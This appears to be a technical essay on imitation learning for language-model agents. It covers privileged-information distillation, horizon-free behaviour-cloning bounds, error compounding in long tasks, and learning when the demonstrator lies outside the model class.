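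Written reasoning does not remove the problem entirely, because the model conditions on that text too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning about a grid, saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model's preferred move switched to the inserted one in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Neutral sentences did not have this effect. Because the researchers wrote the inserted sentence, the result shows how strongly such text can steer an agent but does not measure how often agents mislead themselves.

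There is more evidence on demonstrators who know too much. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems with and without the solution in view. With it, the model's answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 183 per answer to 9. They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind and tested them without solutions:

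| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Answers written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Every training answer was correct, so the damage came from how the demonstrator reached the answers. A demonstrator who has the solution rarely doubts or backtracks, and the imitator copies that confidence without knowing the solution. The two sets of answers also differ greatly in length, which may account for part of the effect, but the result agrees with the coding experiment in *From Patches to Trajectories*. There, the student succeeded less often when its training data included steps that could be justified only by knowing the real fix.

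Training on the student's own attempts does not fully solve this. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an answer, and a copy of the model that is given the solution acts as the teacher, providing probabilities for each next token. This is close to counterfactual teaching with a model as the demonstrator. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for one common loss, the best student matches the teacher's predictions averaged over the hidden information. Training cannot remove the remaining loss, which is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for the first choice between two boxes. The student is no longer deluded, but it is still never shown how to find the answer, because the teacher already has it. When Kim, Luo and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model this way, with a different loss, its AIME 2024 score fell by about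 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher was given less of the solution.

How well distillation works seems to depend heavily on what the teacher knows. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which self-distillation worked when the information hidden from the student was a rule shared by all inputs, such as a system prompt, and failed when it was the answer to one problem. This makes sense because a student can store a shared rule in its weights, after which nothing is hidden. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports success with agents in multi-turn tasks when one model learns the teacher and student roles at once and the teacher also sees a stronger agent's actions. The teacher may be more helpful because it changes along with the student. However, better scores do not prove that the hidden information was useful. In *Privileged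 Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), teachers that saw only the problem often did as well as those that also saw the solution, or better.

Another option is to hide information from the demonstrator. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play maze games while seeing only their immediate surroundings, so that they had to explore. The imitator, which could see the whole maze, learned from these games. It did better on new mazes than an imitator trained on players who had seen everything, and the same was true for a real robot that had to fit pegs into holes. Their bound on the performance gap in new tasks contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ measures how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and $m$ is the number of demonstrated tasks. Halving $I$ lowers this term as much as doubling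 $m$. The bound also has a term for the demonstrator's own mistakes, so the blindfold helps only if the demonstrator can still do the task. For coding agents, this suggests recording engineers who are new to a repository instead of its maintainers, although the records would be longer and more tickets would go unsolved.

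## Do an imitator's errors grow with the length of the task?

An agent with 72 decisions to make has more chances to go wrong than an agent with seven. According to the classical theory of imitation, the expected loss can grow with the square of the number of decisions. A newer analysis shows that, under certain conditions, the loss need not grow at all.

### One early mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical argument. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, so it always acts the same way after the same history. An imitator differs from it with probability $e$ per step, averaged over the demonstrator's own trajectories. When the imitator acts alone, it stays on the demonstrator's path until its first mistake, so the chance of any mistake in $H$ steps is at most $eH$. After that it may be in a situation that no demonstration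 covers, and in the worst case it earns nothing more. If each step is worth up to one point, a mistake costs at most $H$ points, and therefore

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min\{H,\; eH^2\}.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the $H^2$ as the inability to get back on track after a mistake.

Suppose an agent edits one file per step and earns a point for each step that leaves the program compiling. The demonstrator never breaks the program, so the records don't show how to repair it. At each step, the imitator has a 0.001 probability of making an edit that breaks the program, after which the program never compiles again.

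| Steps | Expected loss, one point per step | Bound $eH^2$ | Expected loss, one point at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1,000 | 0.63 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 makes the loss 89 times as large. In the last column, the agent earns a single point if the program compiles at the end, and the loss grows only about as fast as the number of steps. In general, if the total reward in a trajectory is at most $R$, the classical bound is $eHR$.

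### Why the worst cases do not combine

In this argument $e$ is given, but a learner's error rate depends on its data. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator, $n$ the number of recorded trajectories and $\delta$ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The standard result is that $e$ is at most of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, so the performance gap is at most of order $RH\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With a million policies, $\delta = 0.05$, 1,000 trajectories of 72 turns and $R = 1$, this is about 1.2. Two pass rates can't differ by more than 1, so this bound is uninformative.

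Foster and colleagues point out that both halves of this derivation are tight. But the problems where the error rate is as high as the derivation allows are different from those where an error rate of $e$ lowers the reward by $eHR$. Take 1,000 records of 100 steps each, and a candidate policy with an error rate of 0.001. If its errors are scattered, nearly one trajectory in ten contains one, so the policy disagrees with about 95 of the 1,000 records and no reasonable learning algorithm would choose it.

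The policy might instead make all its errors on one rare kind of ticket, where it gets every step wrong. If a thousandth of all tickets are of this kind, the error rate is again 0.001. The records have a 37% chance of containing no such ticket, so the learner could easily choose this policy. Its expected loss is at most $0.001R$, however long the task is.

### Counting each trajectory once

Foster and colleagues turn this into a theorem by measuring errors on whole trajectories. Since log loss on actions also fits whole trajectories, the policy that minimises it satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

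$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof starts with a policy $\pi$ at squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ from the demonstrator. Over trajectories from the demonstrator, the ratio $\sqrt{P^{\pi}(\tau)/P^{\pi^\star}(\tau)}$ has an average of at most $1 - D^2/2$. The product of this ratio over $n$ independent trajectories has an average of at most $(1 - D^2/2)^n \le e^{-nD^2/2}$. The policy $\pi$ can fit the records as well as the demonstrator only if this product is at least 1, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Adding up this probability over all $|\Pi|$ policies and setting the total to $\delta$ gives the bound. $H$ does not appear in the bound because the proof treats each trajectory as one observation.

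To connect this distance to reward, let $\rho(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$ be the probability that, at least once in a trajectory generated by $\pi$, $\pi'$ would choose a different action. If the two policies never disagree, they earn the same reward. Otherwise, their rewards differ by at most $R$. So the performance gap is at most $R\,\rho(\pi^\star \,\|\, \hat\pi)$.

This measure is symmetric, meaning that it doesn't matter which policy acts. The probability that the two never disagree is

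$$1 - \rho(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_{\tau} P_{\text{env}}(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(y_t \mid h_t)\,\pi'(y_t \mid h_t),$$

where $P_{\text{env}}(\tau)$ collects the environment's factors. Swapping $\pi$ and $\pi'$ leaves the product unchanged.

The per-step error rate depends on which policy is acting. In the build example with 1,000 steps, the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at 0.1% of steps when the demonstrator acts, but at 37% when the imitator acts, because it gets every step wrong after breaking the build. The classical argument needs a factor of $H$ to get from the first rate to the second. The probability of at least one disagreement is 63% in both cases, because the two policies see the same things until they first disagree. Records of the demonstrator are therefore enough to estimate this probability for the imitator's own runs.

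For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues show that $\rho$ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. Putting the pieces together,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 4R\,D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \;\le\; \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $R = 1$, a million policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the logarithm is 17.5 and the bound is 0.14. It stays at 0.14 for seven decisions or 64,000. (The factor of 4 is generous. The demonstrator agrees with itself with probability 1 and the imitator agrees with it with probability $1-\rho$, and comparing just these two outcomes gives $D_H^2 \ge 2 - 2\sqrt{1-\rho} \ge \rho$. So a factor of 1 is enough, which brings the bound down to 0.034.)

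The bound is independent of the horizon for a fixed number of trajectories, not for a fixed number of tokens. With a fixed number of tokens, making every trajectory ten times as long leaves a tenth as many trajectories, which makes the bound ten times as large.

### Counting the policies of a real model

A neural network can represent far more than a million policies. A model with $p$ parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{32p}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ can be as large as $32p\ln 2 \approx 22p$. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is $1.55 \times 10^{11}$. With the 313,000 trajectories that Ludwig and colleagues used for such a model, the bound on the gap in pass rate is about 4 million, although the gap cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound below 1 would take over a trillion trajectories, and removing the generous factor of 4 would make little difference.

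By the same calculation, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 from 313,000 trajectories would require so few candidate policies that about 700 bytes could identify any one of them. Fine-tuned models can represent far more policies than that. So the theorem explains why the horizon need not matter, but not why a particular agent works.

The count $|\Pi|$ includes every setting of the weights as a separate policy, although many settings behave almost identically, so a better measure would ignore such duplicates. For policies that score each action with a weighted sum of $d$ features, Foster and colleagues replace $\log|\Pi|$ with roughly $d$. With ten thousand features and 313,000 trajectories, the error would be about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. A network whose weights barely change during fine-tuning may behave a bit like such a policy, but the full network has billions of parameters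 and isn't linear. For networks, Foster and colleagues use the product of the sizes of the weight matrices as a rough indicator of complexity. They leave open which measure would give the right number of demonstrations for every class of policies.

If the learner can also practise in the environment, without seeing rewards, the number of demonstrations it needs may not depend on the number of candidate policies. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) proves a guarantee in which it depends instead on the number of candidate reward functions. There could be far fewer of these than policies, for example when a task has only a few plausible goals. The learner also needs a set of candidate models of the environment that includes the true one, and enough practice to choose among them.

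One can also measure the disagreement directly, without learning theory. Since $\rho$ is symmetric, held-out demonstrations are enough. If the imitator disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator in 30 of 1,000 such trajectories, the performance gap is probably around $0.03R$ or less, whatever the size of the network. For agents that write text, harmless differences, such as `grep -n` versus `grep -rn`, would push the measured disagreement close to 1. A measure that counted only differences in effect would be more useful.

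### Reward at every step and separate policies

When each step can earn a point, $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to $H$. This is still better than the classical $H^2$ bound, and the average loss per step doesn't grow with $H$.

The theorem also relies on **parameter sharing**, which means using the same weights at every step. Older theory often allowed a separate policy for each step. If there are 100 candidates for each of 72 steps, there are $100^{72}$ combinations, and $\log|\Pi|$ is 72 times as large as with one shared choice. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds are:

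| | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One point at the end ($R = 1$) | 0.066 | 2.7 |
| One point per step ($R = 72$) | 4.8 | 193 |

The bounds in the right-hand column exceed the largest possible loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, for small decision processes, quadratic growth is unavoidable when separate policies are learned from records alone, so the classical pessimism is right in this case. A transformer uses the same weights for every token, so it belongs in the left-hand column unless longer tasks require a more complicated policy.

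When there is a reward at every step, linear growth is also the best possible. Foster and colleagues prove that for every $n$ and $H$ there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any learner loses at least $cH/n$ on average, for some constant $c$. Suppose one trajectory in $n$ is spent entirely in a rare situation where the two policies act differently. With probability about 0.37, the records contain no example of it, and the learner has to guess which policy to follow. Half the time it guesses wrong and loses a point at every step spent in that situation, so its expected loss is about $0.18H/n$. The bound holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for corrections during its own attempts.

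### Demonstrators who act at random

A language model that serves as demonstrator usually samples its actions. With a random demonstrator, even a perfect copy would disagree with the original from time to time, so $\rho$ no longer works. For this case Foster and colleagues prove

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; O(1)\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; O(R\log n)\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

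The new quantity is the variance

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}\big[\big(V(h_t) - Q(h_t, y_t)\big)^2\big],$$

where $V(h_t)$ is the demonstrator's expected remaining reward before choosing an action and $Q(h_t, y_t)$ is the expected remaining reward after choosing $y_t$. It adds up how much the demonstrator's random choices matter.

Suppose the demonstrator makes one important choice, taking an approach that works with probability 0.9 and one that fails with probability 0.1. Then $\sigma^2 = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. An imitator that estimates this probability from $n$ records will typically be off by $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.0095 for 1,000 records. Halving this error takes four times as many records, whereas halving the bound for a deterministic demonstrator takes about twice as many.

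Random choices that don't affect the reward add nothing to $\sigma^2$. A teacher that varies its wording or switches between equivalent commands can therefore have a variance near zero, in which case the faster rate holds again, up to a factor of $\log n$. This makes the theorem more relevant to language models than the measure of exact disagreement, although $\log|\Pi|$ is no smaller.

The variance cannot exceed $R^2$, so the bound for a random demonstrator is still independent of the horizon if the only reward is a pass or a fail. If each step can earn a point, $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $H^2$, in which case the number of trajectories needed for a fixed total loss grows with $H^2$ even if all steps share parameters. Foster and colleagues prove that this growth is also unavoidable. For any $\sigma^2$ between $H$ and $H^2$, there is a three-state problem in which every learner has at least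 a one-in-eight chance of losing $c\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$ or more.

In such problems, a single choice can affect the reward for the rest of the task. If no action can change the expected remaining reward by more than one point, then $\sigma^2 \le H$. For 100 steps, that lowers the maximum variance from 10,000 to 100.

### Experiments with longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators on tasks of different lengths. Each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator but started from random weights, so realisability held. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average was at most 1. A larger gap between demonstrator and imitator would therefore mean worse imitation, not just more available reward.

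In Walker2d, a simulated figure learns to walk, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots at enemies. Making these tasks longer doesn't make them more complicated. With the number of trajectories held fixed, the gap hardly changed in Walker2d as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps, and it shrank slightly in Beamrider. Longer games contain more decisions to learn from, which may explain the improvement. In one Walker2d training run, the Hellinger distance also tracked the imitator's reward well.

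The text results were less clear. A small transformer had to complete strings of brackets, for example by adding `])` to `([`, and earned a point for a valid string. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the gap increased as the completions got longer. The gap also increased slightly in a driving game where a car avoids obstacles.

The theory allows for this if longer tasks need more complicated policies. Foster and colleagues support that explanation by showing that the product of the weight-matrix sizes in the demonstrator's network grew with length for the bracket task, and much less for driving. The explanation is plausible, since a longer string can have more brackets open at once. However, the product is only a rough proxy for complexity, and nearly any increase in the gap could be attributed to complexity. For language agents, the important question is whether a longer task requires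 more of the same work, like walking for longer, or something new, and software projects probably involve both.

### Must next-token predictors drift?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models that generate text token by token are "doomed", as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports. If every token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, and the model never returns to it, the chance that $T$ tokens are all correct is $(1-e)^T$. At $e = 0.001$, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and essentially zero for 64,000.

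Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and permanent. If those assumptions held, an agent that passes 62% of its tasks in runs of 64,000 tokens would make only one fatal error per 135,000 tokens. The agent probably makes mistakes far more often and notices most of them, for instance when a test fails. If an agent goes off track with probability 0.01 per step and gets back with probability 0.1, it is on track 91% of the time in the long run. Without recovery, it would have only a 37% chance of still being on track after 100 steps.

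The theorem of Foster and colleagues gives a different objection to LeCun's formula, which holds even if every error is permanent. The formula keeps the error rate per step, $e$, fixed as the text gets longer. But if an imitator learns from full-length trajectories, a fixed number of them limits the chance of *any* disagreement with the expert over the whole trajectory, so the error rate per step has to fall roughly like $1/H$ as the length $H$ grows.

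This objection is limited because the theorem compares training and use at the same length. It gives no guarantee for an agent that learned from 100-step tasks and is then given 1,000-step tasks. If the agent goes fatally wrong in 5% of the short tasks and its error rate per step stays the same, it will fail in about 40% of the long ones, as LeCun's formula predicts.

For the guarantee to be useful, training must also get very close to the best possible fit, because the bound adds up the excess log loss over the whole trajectory. An excess of only 0.0001 per token comes to 6.4 over 64,000 tokens, which makes the bound useless. A factor of $H$ can also return if the demonstrator is outside the class of candidate policies. So drift isn't inevitable for next-token predictors, but the theory doesn't show that current ones avoid it.

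### How success falls with length in practice

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. This alone doesn't show that imitation errors compound, because demonstrators find long tasks harder too. If a teacher solves 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, and its student solves 85% and 25%, the gap is five points in both cases. The studies below measure agents' success rates, not this gap, and many of the agents were also trained on rewards.

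*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for assistants that handle images as well as text, includes an experiment with eight models on 120 tasks from six families. Success fell with task length in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and family. Length was the number of actions in a reference solution. This is a good measure because a failing agent may repeat itself until it reaches the step limit, so counting its own actions would make hard tasks look long. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of agents that use real software, instead groups tasks by the number of turns the models took. Success was generally lower in groups with more turns, but the middle and longest groups did not differ significantly, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the longest.

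Artificial tasks allow more control over the number of steps. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on four such tasks. In one, an agent follows a hidden chain and has to inspect each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four steps, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with 16. A constant error rate would have given 76% at 16 steps, so the error rate must have risen along the way. Across the long runs in the study, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

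Shortening the context, a common way to save money, made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are less trustworthy. Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar decline when models kept a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake had fallen below half. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error in 10,000 steps. They also show that small gains in accuracy per step let an agent complete much longer tasks. If the accuracy per step is a constant $p$, an agent can complete $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps with a 50% chance of making no mistake. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and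 693 at 99.9%.

The best-known data on realistic software tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per human-minute fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. In February 2026, Ord revised this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which accepts an analysis by Hamilton (2026) in which the risk falls during a task, more steeply for humans than for agents.

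Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves cannot settle the question, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves every 10 minutes on half the tasks and every 100 minutes on the rest. Its overall success rate is 47% at 30 minutes and 34% at 60. If every task had the same constant risk, the rate at 60 minutes would be $0.47^2 = 22\%$. The risk therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task, because the longer tasks that the agent completes are almost all easy ones. Real tasks do differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solves another third.

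Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two effects. If the risk is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the success rate on tasks twice as long. In the example, two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed 34% of the time, which matches the success rate on 60-minute tasks. If two runs both succeed more often than the success rate on tasks twice as long, the risk rises within tasks.

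In METR's older data, Zhao finds signs of a rising risk for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, Zhao finds such signs for nine of ten strong models when the analysis includes all tasks, but for none when it includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. No version of the main analysis gives clear evidence of a falling risk. These results assume that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

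Even if the risk rises, compounding errors may not be the cause. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the first minute. To distinguish these explanations, Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths.

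## What if the demonstrator lies outside the model class?

The horizon-free guarantee for behaviour cloning requires realisability, meaning that the demonstrator's policy is in the student's model class. This is doubtful when a small student copies a large teacher or when a model learns from the whole web. Realisability can also fail when the student has limited memory. Suppose a teacher tries a fix at turn 5, the fix fails, and the teacher avoids it at turn 60. A student whose context holds only the last 20 turns has no access to the earlier failure, so it can't copy this behaviour however many demonstrations it trains on.

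The most one can then ask is that the learner do about as well as the best policy in its class. Rohatgi and colleagues measure this with the **approximation factor** $C$ in a guarantee of the form

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2\big(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) + \text{(an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows)}.$$

With an approximation factor of 1 and enough data, the learner would do as well as the best policy in its class. If the factor grows with the horizon, a small mismatch between the class and the demonstrator can make the learner fail at long tasks.

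### How log loss picks the wrong policy

For log loss the factor does grow, and a construction by Rohatgi and colleagues shows why. Here it is with software tickets. One ticket in 1,000 concerns an old Perl script, and one in five concerns the website. The demonstrator always acts the same way after the same history, and any departure from what it does fails the ticket. The learner has just two candidate policies:

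- The *no-Perl* policy matches the demonstrator except on Perl tickets, where it gives each correct action a probability of only 0.1.
- The *careless* policy matches the demonstrator except at the first step of website tickets, which it gets right with probability 0.8.

| | Tickets failed | Log loss per ticket, 10 steps | Log loss per ticket, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Perl policy | 0.1% | 0.023 | 0.230 |
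| Careless policy | 4% | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Minimizing log loss selects the better policy, the no-Perl one, when tickets have 10 steps, but at 100 steps it selects the careless policy, which fails 40 times as often. The no-Perl policy incurs a loss of $\ln 10$ at every step of a Perl ticket, so its penalty grows with the length of the task, even though a ticket can fail only once. More data would not help, because these are the exact expected losses.

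In the original construction, the careless policy's tickets are $H \ln W$ times as common as the rare ones, where $1/W$ is the probability that the better policy gives each correct action on the rare tickets. With $H = 100$ and $W = 10$, website tickets would make up 23% of all tickets. If the best policy's squared Hellinger distance is of order $\varepsilon^2$, log loss then selects a policy whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H \ln W$. Without a limit on $W$, the factor $H \ln W$ can be arbitrarily large.

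Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper bound, in which the factor is of order $H \ln W/\delta$ for a guarantee that fails with probability $\delta$. The $1/\delta$ arises because one unlucky record can decide the outcome in a small dataset. A single 100-step Perl ticket adds as much log loss to the no-Perl policy as about 1,000 website tickets add to the careless one. A simple remedy is to split the records into a few parts, train a separate policy on each of several parts, and use the remaining records to choose among these policies by a more robust comparison. This removes the $1/\delta$ but leaves the factor of $H$.

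### Better objectives and what they cost

The records contain enough information to avoid the growth with $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics that compares policies in pairs. For each recorded trajectory it takes the ratio $x = P^{\pi}(\tau)/P^{\pi'}(\tau)$ and charges policy $\pi$ the amount

$$s(x) = \frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. It then selects the policy whose worst comparison with any rival is the least bad. In the example, a Perl ticket charges the no-Perl policy almost exactly 1, however long the ticket is, and a website ticket credits it with 0.056. The average per ticket is $0.001 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 0.056 \approx -0.010$, so the no-Perl policy wins. In general the factor is a constant, although not a small one: the proof gives 68.

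The estimator needs the probability of each whole trajectory and a search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large networks. If the teacher's own probabilities are available, as with an open-weight model, the learner can instead maximise the sum of $\ln\big(P^{\pi}(\tau) + P^{\pi^\star}(\tau)\big)$ over the records, a simpler objective with a constant factor. The environment's part of each probability cancels. Compared with a perfect policy, the no-Perl policy loses $\ln 2 = 0.69$ on a Perl ticket instead of 230, and maximising the objective selects that policy.

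In practice, however, a student trained on this objective would learn almost nothing from its records until it was very close to the teacher. The objective's gradient on each record is the ordinary log-loss gradient multiplied by $P^\pi/(P^\pi + P^{\pi^\star})$. If the student's log loss exceeds the teacher's by only 0.0001 per token, this multiplier is about $e^{-6.4}$, or 0.2%, on a typical 64,000-token record.

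Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no loss that is a sum over tokens, as log loss is, can have a factor below order $H$ in general. Their theorem covers any method that chooses the policy for each step in turn, without regard to how well the class can match later steps, even if the method knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities up to that step. For agents, the theorem is limited because it concerns classes with a separate policy for each step, unlike a transformer. Also, in the problem used to prove it, the best policy's squared distance is only $2^{-H}$. For 72 steps that is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which is still negligible after multiplying by 72. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee, but it is not evidence of large errors in practice. The ticket example is more worrying because its numbers are realistic.

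To study whether a different kind of efficient method could do better, Rohatgi and colleagues use autoregressive linear models, which choose each token by a softmax over weighted sums of fixed features. Ordinary gradient ascent on the log-likelihood efficiently learns any demonstrator in this class. For demonstrators outside it, roughly speaking, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of $H$, assuming, as is standard in cryptography, that learning parity with noise is hard. That problem is to find a secret subset of bits from random bit strings, each labelled by whether the bits in the subset have an odd sum, when some of the labels are wrong.

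The result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$, and it does not apply when the learner has access to the teacher's probabilities. For models with a vocabulary of only two tokens, an algorithm that learns $K$ tokens at a time as a single unit achieves a factor of order $H/K$, but the computation it needs grows very quickly with $K$. For a coding agent whose run contains 64,000 tokens in 72 turns, learning each turn as a unit would reduce the factor from 64,000 to 72, but nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a large network.

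### Does the problem come from the choice of distance?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reply that the growth comes from measuring error by Hellinger distance. They instead use the KL divergence between whole trajectories, which log loss minimises. This divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, so converting between them is exact. The approximation factor can then be arbitrarily close to 1 at any horizon.

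This is correct, but it doesn't help the user of the agent. In the ticket example with 100 steps, the KL divergence from the demonstrator is 0.230 for the no-Perl policy and 0.045 for the careless one. Log loss chooses the careless policy, which is right by this measure, but the agent then fails 40 times as often as it would with the no-Perl policy. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to get from KL divergence to reward. It bounds the performance gap by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound for the no-Perl policy is 0.34, while its actual gap is 0.001.

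Their bound moves the horizon into the sampling error, which is of order $H \log|\Pi|/n$. They argue that it must appear there even when all steps share one policy, and they prefer it there because more data can reduce a sampling error but not an approximation factor. For long trajectories, though, the bound needs a very large amount of data. With 313,000 trajectories of 64,000 tokens, a million candidate policies and mild assumptions about the other constants, the term is about 3.4, which is too large to rule out any gap in pass rate. Their theorem also requires a limit on how far any candidate's probability can fall below the demonstrator's. Without such a limit, KL divergence can be infinite between policies that behave almost identically, which is partly why Rohatgi and colleagues had considered and rejected it.

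For long agent trajectories, the way misspecification accumulates across tokens may be a bigger difficulty than the approximation factor. If the best student's squared Hellinger distance from its teacher is 0.0001 at each token, the distance over 64,000 tokens is about 1.92, and the maximum is 2. Even an approximation factor of 1 would guarantee nothing in this case. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt whether this way of measuring misspecification suits language-model pretraining. Much of the distance presumably comes from harmless differences in wording or commands, which suggests making assumptions about what counts as success instead of about how the demonstrator behaves.

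### Assuming a simple rule for correct answers

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator, and never sees a score. The learner has a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rules that determine which answers are correct, and the true rule is in this class. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way.

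Maximum likelihood can fail badly when the demonstrator lies outside the model class. Suppose there are two candidate rules for which patches are acceptable for a ticket. The narrow rule accepts 100 patches and the broad rule accepts 101, with only one patch, $P$, in common. The broad rule is the true one, and the demonstrator always submits $P$. A natural model class has one policy per rule, which picks uniformly among the patches that the rule accepts. With $m$ records, the likelihood is $(1/100)^m$ for the narrow rule's policy and $(1/101)^m$ for the broad rule's. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the narrow rule's policy, whose advantage grows with $m$, even though it submits an acceptable patch only 1% of the time.

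The demonstrator was outside that class because it didn't choose evenly among the correct answers. If we enlarge the class to include every way of choosing among the answers that some rule accepts, the likelihood gives no information about how to answer new questions. Suppose all recorded answers are "0", and the candidate rules are "only 0 is correct" and "0 and 1 are both correct". A policy that answers 0 to every recorded question and 1 to every other question has the highest possible likelihood, but if the first rule is true, it answers every new question incorrectly.

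A flexible network would very likely learn to submit $P$ in the first case and to answer 0 in the second, so neither example shows that real fine-tuning fails. But the examples do show that this success would come from the network's own tendencies and not from maximising likelihood, which means a proof of success must account for those tendencies.

### A learner that weighs the rules

The method of Joshi and colleagues keeps a weight for each rule:

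1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. For the next question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it, counting the rules that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's. Leave the other weights alone, and go back to step 2.

In the patch example, both rules accept $P$ and at most one accepts any other patch, so the learner submits $P$ from the start.

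The last step matters when the rules conflict. Suppose there are four rules, each with weight 1, and for some question two accept only answer X, one accepts both X and Y, and one accepts only Y. The learner chooses X, with a weight of 3 against 2. If the demonstrator then answers Y, the first two rules drop to zero, the third stays at 1 and the fourth rises to 2. The learner doesn't know whether X was wrong, because the third rule allows both answers, so it raises the fourth rule's weight in case X was wrong.

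The proof takes a few lines. The total weight never increases, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it. The rules that accept only the demonstrator's answer, which gain weight, therefore weigh no more than the rules that accept only the learner's, which lose all of theirs. The true rule never drops to zero, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes it is at least $2^M$, but the total started at $|\mathcal{R}|$. Hence

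$$M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, whatever the order of the questions. Without the doubling step, a majority vote among the surviving rules could make about half a million mistakes, because each mistake might eliminate only one rule.

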